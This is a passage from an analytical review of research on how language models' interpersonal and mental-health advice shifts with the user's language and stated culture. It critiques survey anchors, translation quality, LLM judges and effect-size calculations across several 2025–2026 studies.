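Jeripity Venkata emphasizes that the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than the survey suggests. The paper attributes this to the models having learned an outdated stereotype of Japan as a hierarchical society.

Japan's average anchor of 4.11 is the highest of the ten, mainly because four of its ten anchors are 5.00. Two come from the question about religion. The other two, for the marriage dilemmas, come from Q45, where 81% of World Values Survey respondents in Japan called greater respect for authority a bad thing and only 2% called it a good thing. In the paper, this counts as acceptance of divorce. If those four anchors were 3.9, the negative gap would disappear.

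In a robustness check, the paper drops the wife's career dilemma and both marriage dilemmas, and Japan's gap grows to −0.48. This removes the survey questions about authority and university, leaving an average of anchors about religion, confidence in the government and female executives. That average is no better a measure of how Japanese people think about parents, doctors or therapy.

In the World Values Survey (2021) data for 1981, about 80% of Japanese respondents already said greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, so the answers to this question also don't fit the idea that the stereotype was once true.

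Some independent evidence suggests that Japan is less traditional than its reputation. *Family policy from a global perspective* places Japan and South Korea among the leading countries on an index of autonomy built from the World Values Survey. The World Values Survey's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021), a summary by the Dentsu Institute, reports that people in Japan trust their families and consider them important but feel little duty to provide long-term care for their parents. In the case of the eldest child with the job offer, a model that assumes a strong Japanese duty to stay at home could well be relying on a stereotype. Someone should test this with a question about caring for parents.

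### What doesn't depend on the survey

None of this affects the comparison between languages, because both sides of it subtract the same anchor:

(Hindi score − anchor) − (English score − anchor) = Hindi score − English score

Users who say they are from India get advice that averages 2.93 in Hindi and 3.05 in English. These averages are 0.71 and 0.83 above the paper's anchor of 2.22, but would be 0.57 and 0.45 below an anchor of 3.50. With either anchor, the Hindi average is 0.12 lower than the English one.

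The meaning of the −0.12 depends on the anchor. Asking in Hindi moves the advice closer to Indian opinion with the first anchor and further from it with the second. The study can therefore measure how much a language moves the advice, but not whether the advice moves towards the views of the people who speak that language.

The contrast between private life and work also holds. Adding the anchors back to the published gaps gives the judges' average scores, which are about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.1 for the manager. The models are more cautious about confronting a boss, but the employee in that dilemma has warned that speaking up could seriously damage their career, so the caution may be ordinary prudence and have little to do with respect for hierarchy.

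### Better questions from the same survey

Wave 7 of the World Values Survey has much better matches for several dilemmas. For the eldest child, Q38 asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. For the student, Q27 asks whether making their parents proud has been one of the respondent's main goals. For the wife's career, Q33 asks whether men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, and Q35 asks whether a wife who earns more than her husband is almost certain to cause problems. Q17 covers obedience as a quality to encourage in children. Q185, listed in the survey's catalogue (World Values Survey, 2024), asks how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. Suitable questions are harder to find for the dismissive doctor and the family that opposes therapy.

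Even with better questions, survey answers and advice scores would be on different scales. Someone can strongly agree that children should care for their parents and still tell a friend to take a job abroad. A 4 on Q38 therefore may not correspond to any particular score that a judge would give the advice.

The survey is more useful for comparing countries with one another. For example, if Indians feel a much stronger duty to parents than Germans do, we can check whether advice to Indians on the eldest child leans further towards the family than advice to Germans. Jeripity Venkata ran an overall test like this, correlating the ten countries' anchors with the advice they received. The rank correlations for the three models were between 0.37 and 0.42, with p-values from 0.23 to 0.29. Correlations of that size aren't convincing with only ten countries, and even a strong one would have been hard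 to interpret because the questions were mismatched. Repeating the test with Q38 and Q185 would take little work, since all the data are public.

### One language, many countries

Jeripity Venkata compares Spanish advice with Mexican opinion, but Spanish speakers who don't name a country could live in many others. The natural yardstick for an unlabelled question is an average over the countries it might come from:

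norm for a language = sum over countries of (share of questions from that country × average opinion there)

Each country's share should reflect how many of the assistant's users live there, which may differ a lot from how many of the language's speakers do. If, for example, 70% of the Spanish questions come from a country with an average of 3.5 and 30% from one with an average of 2.5, the norm is 3.2. Advice aimed at that norm would be somewhat too family-minded for the first group and clearly too individualist for the second.

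English poses the same problem on a larger scale, and Arabic is the everyday language of societies from Morocco to the Gulf. For these languages, a model may serve people better by giving balanced advice or asking where the user lives than by confidently adapting to the language.

A country average can also be the wrong comparison when a language is spoken mostly in one country. India's average includes speakers of Tamil, Bengali and many other languages besides Hindi, and plenty of Indians write to assistants in English. The World Values Survey asks respondents which language they speak at home, so researchers could at least calculate separate averages for Hindi speakers.

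### More than one way to put the group first

The single scale from collectivist to individualist raises a further difficulty. Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues, in *Varieties of Interdependence and the Emergence of the Modern West* (2022), argue that most societies outside the West are interdependent, but in different ways. They describe four forms:

- In East Asia, people protect relationships by avoiding conflict and playing themselves down.
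- In Arab societies, they assert themselves, because personal strength and honour help to protect the family or tribe.
- In Latin America, they express emotions openly, especially warm ones that bring people closer.
- In South Asia, they argue, and use argument to settle conflicts and advance the interests of their group.

Three of these outwardly resemble Western individualism. Kitayama and colleagues support distinguishing them from it with experiments on the purpose of the behaviour. In one, Westerners rated themselves more favourably after thinking about what set them apart from family and friends, while Arabs did so after thinking about what they shared with them. In another, Chileans, Colombians and Mexicans reported expressing more emotion than European Americans did. But like the Japanese, and unlike the Americans, they reported expressing feelings such as closeness and guilt more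 than pride and anger.

This matters for scoring advice. A reply might tell the eldest child to argue openly for the job at a family meeting, with the parents' needs in mind. In India that could be thoroughly interdependent, but a judge who associates interdependence with East Asian restraint might give it a 4. The same judge could misread advice telling an Egyptian user to take pride in the offer and in what it will do for the family's standing. Conversely, a model that has learned one generic form of collectivism might advise everyone outside the West to keep the peace, and get a low score in every language even though the advice suits only some of the speakers.

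Psychologists dispute parts of the proposed four forms. Krys and colleagues (2022) concluded from people's descriptions of themselves that Latin Americans are at least as independent as Westerners. Kitayama and colleagues reply that expressiveness serves relationships in Latin America, but the questionnaires count it as independence. They also acknowledge that the evidence on South Asia is incomplete. Their scheme has no African form, though Amber Gayle Thalmayer's topic at APS's *Varieties of Interdependence* symposium (2026) was a "self-promotive" interdependence in Sub-Saharan Africa. If she is right, readers could also mistake interdependence for independence in the study's Nigerian scores.

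Kitayama and colleagues distrust surveys more generally, because people are not very aware of their own habits. This objection seems weaker for advice. Someone deciding whether to move abroad is partly asking what they owe their parents, and their conscious beliefs about that are relevant even if their habits differ.

### Asking people which answer they prefer

Researchers can show people several answers and ask which they like best, which avoids converting survey opinions into advice scores. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The work, mostly by researchers at Meta, also produced Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons of model answers, made by people in the same five countries.

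For the main survey, the researchers wrote 60 everyday requests and prepared four answers to each. One answer was balanced, two leaned towards opposite values, and the fourth was the default reply of the model Llama 3.3 70B. Professional translators put the requests and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and each participant chose a favourite answer to 20 of the requests. The analysis focused on two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey. The first is between traditional and religious values and secular ones. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might appeal to their faith and another might just reassure them that healing takes time. The second is between economic and physical security ("survival") and individual autonomy ("self-expression").

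In all five countries, people's preferences clustered around the balanced answers but varied widely. Every country had substantial numbers of people with each of the four combinations of values, so no single style of advice would suit Indians or Americans in general.

The models varied much less. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models the same requests in English and used GPT-4o to judge which values the replies favoured. Almost all of the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, a range that covered only 41% of the human preference scores. The 41% is a fairly generous count, because it includes everyone who scored at least as high on both contrasts as the lowest model scores. This supports the suspicion, which Jeripity Venkata's anchors couldn't confirm, that models asked in English lean further towards autonomy than many of the people who use them.

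The requests included travel tips and help with writing, so the result may not carry over to advice about marriage and ageing parents, but the method would. Researchers could write several answers to the eldest child's dilemma, ranging from "take the job" to "stay with your parents", and ask people in each country to choose among them in their own language. The same judges could then score the chosen answers and the models' answers on one scale.

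In Zhang and colleagues' tests in other languages, the French, Italian and Portuguese replies leaned the same way as the English ones, but less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Hindi also stood out in the ten dilemmas, so two studies with different questions and judges have found that it shifts models' replies more than several other languages do. Indians differ widely from one another, so a model that leaned traditional in all its Hindi replies would suit some of them better and others worse.

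## Six hundred interpersonal questions answered in thirteen languages

Jeripity Venkata used only ten dilemmas and couldn't separate the language of the question from the language of the reply. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, used 600 questions and varied the two separately. They covered English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Persian, Turkish, German, Dutch, Swedish, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, but not Hindi.

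The researchers mainly wanted to know whether an English persona prompt, such as "You are a native Korean speaker", produces the same advice as asking in Korean. They also collected answers to English prompts without a persona, so their data show how changing the language affects the advice.

### The questions and their translations

The questions come from Interpersonal Skills Stack Exchange, a public advice forum. Won and Hu took the top 150 under each of four tags (work, friends, relationships and family) and excluded any tagged with a country. A typical one is "How to ask my father-in-law to stop entering our house unannounced?" The writer has already decided that the father-in-law should stop and only wants to know how to tell him. A model therefore has less room to put the family first than it did with Jeripity Venkata's "What should I do?" The forum is in English, so even a model answering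 in Arabic is responding to problems that English-speaking users thought worth posting.

Won and Hu translated the questions with a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's open translation model. It produced 32 versions of each question in each language and translated each version back into English four times. Another program then compared the back-translations with the original question using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two sentences have nearly the same meaning. Of the five versions with the highest average similarity, Won and Hu kept the one whose back-translations varied least. The selected translations have an average similarity of 0.928, ranging from 0.876 for Japanese and 0.879 for Korean to 0.976 for Spanish.

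An example from the paper helps explain what 0.928 means. One rejected Korean version of "How can I ask my parents to respect my privacy?" asks how the parents will respect the writer's privacy. It drops the request but still scores 0.929. The winning version, at 0.978, keeps the meaning but uses the bare word for parents and an impersonal, bookish ending. The runner-up, at 0.974, uses the respectful word for parents and sounds like something a person would say. Translating back into English hides most of that difference.

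Haznitrama and Oh (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*. They tested ten translation systems on film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Every system preserved literal meaning better than tone, and tone better than social fit. In six-turn conversations, a larger version of NLLB-200 met 45% of the criteria, compared with 92–94% for the general-purpose language models. None of these translations started from English, so the 45% figure doesn't apply directly to Won and Hu's questions, but some of those questions probably sound odd or curt to a native speaker.

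### Five versions of each question

For Korean, the five versions are:

- The English baseline, where the model answers the original question in English.
- A retranslated question, which has gone into Korean and back into English before the model answers it in English.
- A Korean question that the model answers in English.
- A native-language answer, where the model reads the question and answers it in Korean, then translates its answer into English.
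- A persona prompt, where the model gets the original English question after "You are a native Korean speaker" and answers in English.

None of the versions includes a country label, so a question in Korean again also suggests the asker's nationality. They all include an instruction to give only the direct answer, without explanation, which isn't how most people ask for advice.

Eight models answered the questions: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. In a separate task, each model had to choose the best of three kinds of action for each of the same questions. Confrontation meant raising the issue directly with the other person or an authority figure. Disengagement meant pausing, reducing or avoiding contact. Redirection covered less direct approaches, such as reframing the issue, seeking mediation or changing the channel of communication.

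This choice is the cleanest measure in the study because the model replies with a single English label, which needs no translation or scoring by another model.

### Less confrontation in other languages

In English, the models chose confrontation for 34.1% of questions, redirection for 52.0% and disengagement for 13.9%. In the native-language version, they chose confrontation for 28.8%, redirection for 57.6% and disengagement for 13.5%. The net change was about one question in nineteen, nearly all of it from confrontation to redirection.

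The average hides large differences between groups of languages. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the models chose confrontation. For the original English, it was 34.1%.

| Languages | Retranslated question | Foreign question, English answer | Native-language answer | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 33.0 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | 36.1 | 28.7 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
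| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 35.3 | 32.2 | 30.7 | 33.4 |
| German, Dutch, Swedish | 37.2 | 35.1 | 34.1 | 37.0 |
| All twelve | 35.4 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 32.3 |

Confrontation fell by 11.1 points, or one question in nine, for the East Asian languages, by 6.6 points for Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and by 3.4 points for the Romance languages. It didn't change for German, Dutch and Swedish.

The retranslated questions show how much translation alone affects the results. They raised confrontation by 1.3 points overall, so they can't explain the fall. But they raised it by 3.1 points for the Germanic languages, where the similarity scores are high. If a slightly reworded English question can move the result by three points, the 3.4-point fall for Spanish, Italian and Portuguese is weak evidence that language changes the advice.

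More worryingly, the models may have reacted to clumsy translations. The two groups that moved most, East Asian and Middle Eastern, also have the lowest similarity scores, averaging 0.89 and 0.90 against 0.95 for Germanic and 0.97 for Romance. A model might well be more cautious when a question reads strangely, and translating the question back into English could remove the strangeness before anyone measured its effect. The persona prompts are some evidence against this, because they use the original English question and confrontation still fell by 6.1 points for the East Asian personas. So the models seem to associate these languages with avoiding confrontation, though bad translations may have enlarged the effect.

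#### Claude moved much more than the others

The paper's breakdown by model leaves out the English baseline, so the best available comparison is with the retranslated question.

| Model | Retranslated question | Native-language answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.4 | 19.3 | −19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 39.1 | 31.7 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 36.8 | 30.8 | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.2 | 29.4 | −5.8 |
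| Qwen 3.6 27B | 34.6 | 29.0 | −5.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 24.1 | 18.7 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48.9 | 46.3 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26.1 | 25.5 | −0.6 |

All eight models moved in the same direction, but Claude accounts for over a third of the average change. Without it, the average fall would be 4.8 points instead of 6.6. Won and Hu mark native-language choices as significantly different from the model's own English baseline only for Claude and Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest Gemma.

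Claude was also the model whose advice became more collectivist in the user's own language in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. That experiment tested a different version of Claude and used a different measure, so the agreement may be a coincidence. If it isn't, Claude's advice depends more on the language of the question than its competitors' advice does.

For most users, the choice of model matters more than the language. Even within the same family, Gemma 4 31B picked confrontation in 46.3% of its native-language choices and Gemma 4 E4B in 18.7%.

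Answers to family questions changed the most. Confrontation fell from 32.7% with the retranslated question to 23.6%, compared with a fall from 28.4% to 23.8% for work questions. It fell by 7.4 points for questions about relationships and 5.1 points for questions about friends.

### The written advice became less attentive to relationships

Won and Hu had GPT-4o rate each written answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects of style, including directness, concreteness and social attunement (attention to the other person's feelings and the relationship). GPT-4o also rated eight kinds of practical help, such as planning, problem solving and pointing out consequences. The paper combines these eight ratings into one score, which it calls behavioural scaffolding. The results below are standardised differences from the English baseline and can be read roughly like Cohen's d.

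| Version | Social attunement | Emotional expressiveness | Practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retranslated question | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Foreign question, English answer | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.32 |
| Native-language answer | −0.38 | −0.30 | −0.54 |
| Persona prompt | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.98 |

GPT-4o rated native-language advice as less focused on relationships than English advice. The drop was largest for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (−0.46) and smallest for the Romance languages (−0.31). The forced-choice results seemed to support the opposite expectation, that advice in East Asian languages would be more interdependent.

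The version with a foreign question and an English answer helps explain the conflict. Changing the question's language alone reduced confrontation to 30.1%, close to the 28.8% of the native-language version, but lowered social attunement by only 0.12. Most of the fall in attunement appeared only when the model also answered in the other language and then translated its answer.

Some of the tact may have been lost when the answers were translated back into English. Japanese verb forms convey respect, formality and social distance, as *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, points out, and English grammar has no equivalent. A Japanese answer that shows someone how to address their father-in-law could be very considerate in its verb endings but read as plain instructions in English. Or the models may actually write less considerate advice in Japanese. Native speakers could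 settle this by rating the original Japanese answers.

The judge is a second problem. GPT-4o read everything in English, so it couldn't react to Korean text as such, which was a danger with Jeripity Venkata's judges. But only the native-language answers had been translated. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's judgements are biased towards the typical patterns of machine-translated text, especially for languages with less training data. If the same bias affects ratings of style, it would inflate the native-language answers' scores. Their real fall from the English baseline would then be larger than −0.38, and part of their advantage over the persona answers would come from the translation.

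Won and Hu also tried a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 of the questions and three of the models. Its judgments matched GPT-4o's on the direction of the difference between native-language and persona answers for all five aspects of style and seven of the eight kinds of practical help. This is good evidence that the differences don't come from a quirk of GPT-4o, but both judges were given the same translations, so it doesn't rule out an effect of translation.

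### A "native speaker" in English gives different advice

Persona answers used more positive and friendly words than native-language answers, but scored lower on attention to the relationship (by 0.20) and practical help (by 0.44). They were also generally more direct and less concrete. The difference in directness is the least certain. It was practically zero for Spanish, and Claude Sonnet 5's ratings of GPT-4o's answers showed an increase, while GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers showed none. The gaps in attention to the relationship and concreteness were smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean than for several European languages.

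On the forced-choice questions, the models chose confrontation 3.5 percentage points more often with persona prompts than with the native-language version, but the ranking of the language groups stayed the same. With German, Dutch and Swedish personas, the rate rose above the English baseline to 37.0%, compared with 34.1% when the questions were asked in those languages. Retranslating the questions shifted the results by as much without any persona, so the increase may not reflect a stereotype of blunt northern Europeans.

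Won and Hu's tables suggest that the differences are not broadly consistent across models, although Won and Hu describe them that way. Each figure below is the persona result minus the native-language result.

| Model | Confrontation (points) | Social attunement | Practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +11.1 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | +7.4 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4o | +5.4 | −0.63 | −0.96 |
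| Gemma 4 26B | +2.9 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | +1.3 | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | +1.2 | −0.23 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.7 | −0.26 | −0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.9 | −0.50 | −0.64 |

The three proprietary models at the top account for 86% of the overall gap in confrontation. The average gap among the five open models is less than one point. The gap in practical help comes from GPT-4o and the open models, and has almost disappeared in Claude and GPT-5.5.

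Claude's persona answers score almost the same as its native-language answers on these two ratings, but the persona makes it choose confrontation far more often. With Gemma 4 31B, the ratings change a lot but the choice hardly changes. A researcher who measured only the style of the advice would therefore conclude that the persona is a good substitute for the native language in Claude but a poor one in Gemma, while measuring only the choice of action would lead to the opposite conclusion.

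The gap between the two methods persists under some sensible checks. Won and Hu repeated the analysis using only translations with a similarity of at least 0.95, which left 56% of the question–language pairs but only 23% of the Japanese ones. Persona prompts still led models to choose confrontation more often in the same languages as before. Specifying in the prompt that the native speaker grew up with the language, or currently uses it, didn't reverse the overall result either, though they tried this only with Claude and the smallest Gemma.

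### The boyfriend who "didn't mean to"

The paper opens with a question about a boyfriend who says "I didn't mean to" whenever he gets feedback. GPT-5.5 answered it in Korean, and also in English as a native Korean speaker. Both answers are scripts for the user to say to him, and both begin by accepting that he meant no harm.

The Korean answer continues gently, telling him what his action did to the user and adding, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". The persona answer tells him to stop defending himself: "I'm asking you to take responsibility". GPT-4o gave the Korean answer 5 and the persona answer 3 for both social attunement and problem solving.

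The two answers differ in wording, but both have the user talk to the boyfriend about his behaviour, which counts as confrontation under the study's definition. Yet in the separate choice task, GPT-5.5 picked redirection for the Korean version and confrontation for the persona. A different action would be, for example, to stop raising the matter for a while or to ask a counsellor to mediate. The part of the Korean answer that Won and Hu print includes no such advice.

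This makes the percentages harder to interpret. They show which label a model picks when forced to choose, and that label can differ from the advice a user would read. Won and Hu could measure how often this happens by classifying the written answers they already have into the same three categories.

The example also isn't typical of GPT-5.5. Over all twelve languages, its persona answers scored 0.45 higher on social attunement than its native-language answers.

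Asked how to deal with a wife who keeps changing agreed plans, Gemma 4 31B chose confrontation in both its German answer and its persona answer, but the wording differed. The German answer recommends a calm conversation about how unsettling the changes are and why she makes them. The persona answer proposes fixing plans 24 to 48 hours ahead and treating them as final.

### Is less confrontation more interdependent?

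Won and Hu didn't score whether advice puts the individual or the group first, but research on how people handle conflict offers an indirect link. Cardon and Okoro (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Cultural Propositions about Conflict Management Styles*, examined face-negotiation theory, which concerns how people protect their own and others' standing in a dispute. The theory predicts that people in individualist cultures tend to dominate, while people in collectivist cultures more often cooperate, compromise, avoid the conflict or give way.

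*Self-construal, face concerns and conflict management strategies* (Yamini, Fousiani and Wisse, 2023) pooled 33 studies and found partial support. People who saw themselves as more independent were more likely to force their position on others, while those who saw themselves as more interdependent were more likely to solve the problem jointly or yield. *Culture and Conflict Management Strategy* (2025) found similar links among 608 people in Greece, the Netherlands and the United States.

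The study defines confrontation much more broadly than forcing, so the East Asian results don't clearly show a shift towards interdependence. Someone who calmly asks their father-in-law to ring first, and then agrees on visiting times with him, has "confronted" him under this definition, even though they are solving the problem together. Redirection is just as mixed a category. It includes seeking a compromise, which fits the collectivist pattern, and sending an email instead of talking, which could suit anyone.

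The link is even weaker for Arabic. Kitayama and colleagues describe Arab interdependence as assertive, so a model following Arab norms could recommend standing up to someone for the family's sake. Less confrontational advice would then depart from those norms.

The Korean answer to the boyfriend question shows that the labels are a poor guide to orientation. It is the softer of the two answers, but it still focuses on what the boyfriend's action did to the user. I-statements and respect for feelings are also standard in English-language relationship advice. The fall in confrontation is therefore modest evidence that advice is more interdependent in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and very weak evidence for the other languages.

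Won and Hu warn that their results aren't evidence about real language communities, and that someone would have to check which method comes closer to what actual speakers say. Softer advice may not always be closer. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026) compared how language models and Indonesian people used five styles of handling conflict to resolve the same moral dilemmas. Both groups collaborated most often, but the Indonesians used all five styles fairly evenly, while most of the models relied heavily on collaborating, often in more than 75% of their answers. Two smaller models adapted to the region came closer to the human answers, partly because they chose competing more often.

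## Whether to recommend a therapist, asked in English and in Chinese

Softer advice about a father-in-law probably does little harm. Softer advice about depression can do a lot, because someone who goes without treatment may get worse. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, tested whether two models were as ready to suggest a therapist in Chinese as in English. (Therapy also comes up in Jeripity Venkata's ten dilemmas, but there a doctor has already recommended it.)

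### A friend with no energy

The models had to answer as someone whose friend has just written that they can't concentrate on anything and have no energy. Both friends are bilingual. In half of the runs, both grew up in China with Chinese as their first language, and in the other half, both are native English speakers living in the United States.

The model then rated how depressed the friend seemed and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist, both from 0 to 100. On the second scale, 0 meant "definitely will not" and 100 meant "definitely will".

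In July 2025, Jia and colleagues tested four conditions, combining two languages with two backgrounds. They ran each condition 100 times on ChatGPT-4o and 100 times on DeepSeek-V3, clearing the conversation after every answer. Both models first came out in 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

The background instruction is a persona prompt that stays the same when the language changes, so the experiment isolates a language effect. However, the model never advises a user as itself.

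| Model and rating | English | Chinese | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, depression | 68.22 | 66.70 | 1.52 | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o, recommending a therapist | 81.20 | 72.27 | 8.93 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3, depression | 62.87 | 40.00 | 22.87 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, recommending a therapist | 69.98 | 46.10 | 23.88 | 3.1 |

### Why nine points make such a large d

For ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, the paper reports F = 211.26 and a partial eta squared of 0.348. The second figure means that language accounts for about 35% of the variation that remains after setting aside the effects of the friends' background. The averages and standard deviations (4.23 in English, 7.58 in Chinese) are enough to work out Cohen's d:

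difference = 81.20 − 72.27 = 8.93

typical spread = √((4.23² + 7.58²) / 2) = 6.14

d = 8.93 / 6.14 = 1.45

Converting partial eta squared to d gives almost the same value, 2 × √(0.348 / 0.652) = 1.46. With a d of 1.45, a randomly chosen English answer scores higher than a randomly chosen Chinese one about 85% of the time.

That effect sounds misleadingly strong compared with those in the experiments on bilingual people. Jia and colleagues took the friend's message from a human study by Heller, Grant and colleagues (2023), *Culturally Anchored Mental-Health Attitudes*. They had asked 201 native Chinese speakers living in the United States whether a person with symptoms of depression should see a therapist, also on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 85.86 in English and 75.34 in Chinese. This 10.5-point difference is larger than ChatGPT-4o's, but its d is only 0.62.

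People's answers typically differed from their average by about 17 points. ChatGPT-4o's answers varied much less because they came from one model rating the same message repeatedly. Dividing ChatGPT-4o's 8.93-point difference by the human spread of 17 gives an effect size (d) of 0.53.

DeepSeek-V3 was an extreme case, rating the friend's depression at exactly 40 in all 200 Chinese runs. The paper reports an effect size (d) of 76.90 for this comparison, which must be an error, because its t-test implies about 9.2.

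The tiny p-values also need caution, because they apply only to this one message in this one translation. Another thousand runs would make them smaller without showing whether the result holds for other messages or translations.

Later studies of people found smaller differences than the first. Heller and colleagues found no difference among 195 people in Beijing, who had first read about someone with symptoms of diabetes. Two further studies there, without the diabetes story, found differences of about 4 points (d = 0.19 in both). ChatGPT-4o's shift is about twice that and DeepSeek-V3's about six times. People also rated the person's depression about the same in both languages, whereas DeepSeek-V3's rating dropped by 23 points.

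### The friends' country had a different effect

ChatGPT-4o does not seem to have treated Chinese simply as a sign that the friends were from China, because stating that they were from China had a different effect. Its depression rating was higher for friends with a Chinese background (68.63) than for those with an American one (66.30), but lower when the question was in Chinese than when it was in English. The background had no significant effect on whether ChatGPT-4o would recommend a therapist.

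In DeepSeek-V3, language and background worked in the same direction. The published averages imply these scores for recommending a therapist:

| Language of the prompt | Friends from China | Friends from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| Chinese | 36.0 | 56.2 |

Switching to Chinese lowered the score by 31 points for the Chinese friends and 17 for the American ones. (The paper prints the same standard deviation, 7.58, for both models' Chinese recommendations. That is too small for DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese answers average 36 in one half and 56 in the other, so the d of 3.1 above comes from the F statistic instead.)

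### Stigma scales and missed symptoms

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) looked for a possible cause by giving GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B questionnaires that psychologists use to measure stigma around mental illness. The items cover what respondents think most people believe, respondents' own views, the attitudes of health professionals, and shame about getting help. One reads, "It would make me feel inferior to ask a therapist for help."

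Each model got seven scores in each language, and 13 of the 14 comparisons showed more stigma in Chinese. On shame about getting help, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English (d = 1.09), and Qwen3 averaged 2.41 and 2.20 (d = 0.27). All four averages are below the midpoint, so even in Chinese the models' answers leaned against the idea that getting help is shameful, though less strongly than in English.

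To see whether the difference carried over from questionnaires to practical judgements, Xu and Hu added two tasks.

In one test, the models had to spot stigmatising remarks in conversations about a character with mental health difficulties. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, and Qwen3 caught 54.7% and 44.1%. When the models flagged a conversation, they were right more than 92% of the time in both languages.

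In the other task, the models graded the depression in 1,000 social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. Neither did this well, with accuracy between 42% and 45%. GPT-4o graded 43 posts too low in Chinese but not in English, and 11 too low in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. Each model therefore graded about three more posts per hundred too low in Chinese than in English.

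Most of the downward shift was in posts labelled moderate or severe, where a low grade is most dangerous. Both models tended to grade the milder posts too high, but less so in Chinese, so the shift improved those grades.

The posts were translations from English, and the result depends somewhat on the translation service. With Google's translations instead of DeepL's, and fewer runs, GPT-4o's figures were 24 and 15, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Qwen3's figures still differed clearly, at 33 and 10.

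### Why a model might suggest therapy less often in Chinese

The availability of therapists can't explain much of the language effect. Therapists may be harder to find in China, and a sensible friend would take that into account, but then the advice should depend on the friends' country rather than the language of the question. ChatGPT-4o's recommendations followed the language and not the country, and DeepSeek-V3 was 17 points less likely to recommend a therapist when asked in Chinese, even when both friends were American.

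Weaker recognition of symptoms in Chinese fits DeepSeek-V3's scores better than ChatGPT-4o's. ChatGPT-4o rated the friend as almost equally depressed in both languages but was 9 points less likely to suggest a therapist in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3's two ratings fell by nearly the same amount, as they would if it had missed the symptoms. But recognition doesn't fully explain DeepSeek-V3's scores. Its depression rating in Chinese was always 40, yet its recommendation score was 20 points lower for the Chinese friends than for the American ones.

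Other experiments also suggest that models recognise depression less well in Chinese. Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, had models pick the more depressed patient in each of 66 pairs of interviews with simulated patients. GPT-4o-mini was right for 95% of the pairs in English and 86% in Mandarin, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 94% and 85%. But a model also played the patients, so the scores may have been lower in Mandarin because those interviews contained fainter signs of depression.

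The friend's message mentions only tiredness and poor concentration. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) cites clinical studies finding that many East Asian patients report bodily symptoms such as fatigue where Western patients report sadness. In one study it cites, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients came to the doctor with bodily symptoms of depression, compared with 13% of white Australians. A model that had learned this pattern might treat tiredness as a stronger sign of depression when the question is in Chinese. ChatGPT-4o rated the friend as slightly more depressed when the friends were Chinese, but not when the question was in Chinese.

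Sakai and colleagues tested this knowledge directly by asking five models to choose the symptoms of a depressed person from one of six countries. When the questions were in English, the models' choices matched the clinical pattern in only 3 of 30 set-ups. Asking in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the choices closer to that pattern in half of the set-ups, but moved GPT-4o's choices further from it.

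That leaves interdependent norms and stigma, which are hard to separate. A 2026 review, *Values, belief systems and mental health stigma*, describes a study of Latino and Asian students in which those who placed more importance on their family and in-group also expressed more stigma and saw less need for treatment.

Heller and colleagues' last study supports values slightly more than stigma as an explanation for the language effect, at least in people. Participants with more traditional values recommended treatment less when they answered in Chinese, but their values made no difference in English (the interaction was marginal, at p = 0.06). Scores on stigma questionnaires didn't explain the effect, and attitudes to seeking professional help were a little more positive in Chinese.

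Low use of therapy isn't inevitable in an interdependent culture either. *Experiences of seeking and accessing medical care among persons with major depression* cites older surveys in which 22.7% of depressed people in Beijing and Shanghai sought medical help within a year, compared with 51.9% in the United States and 70% in Japan.

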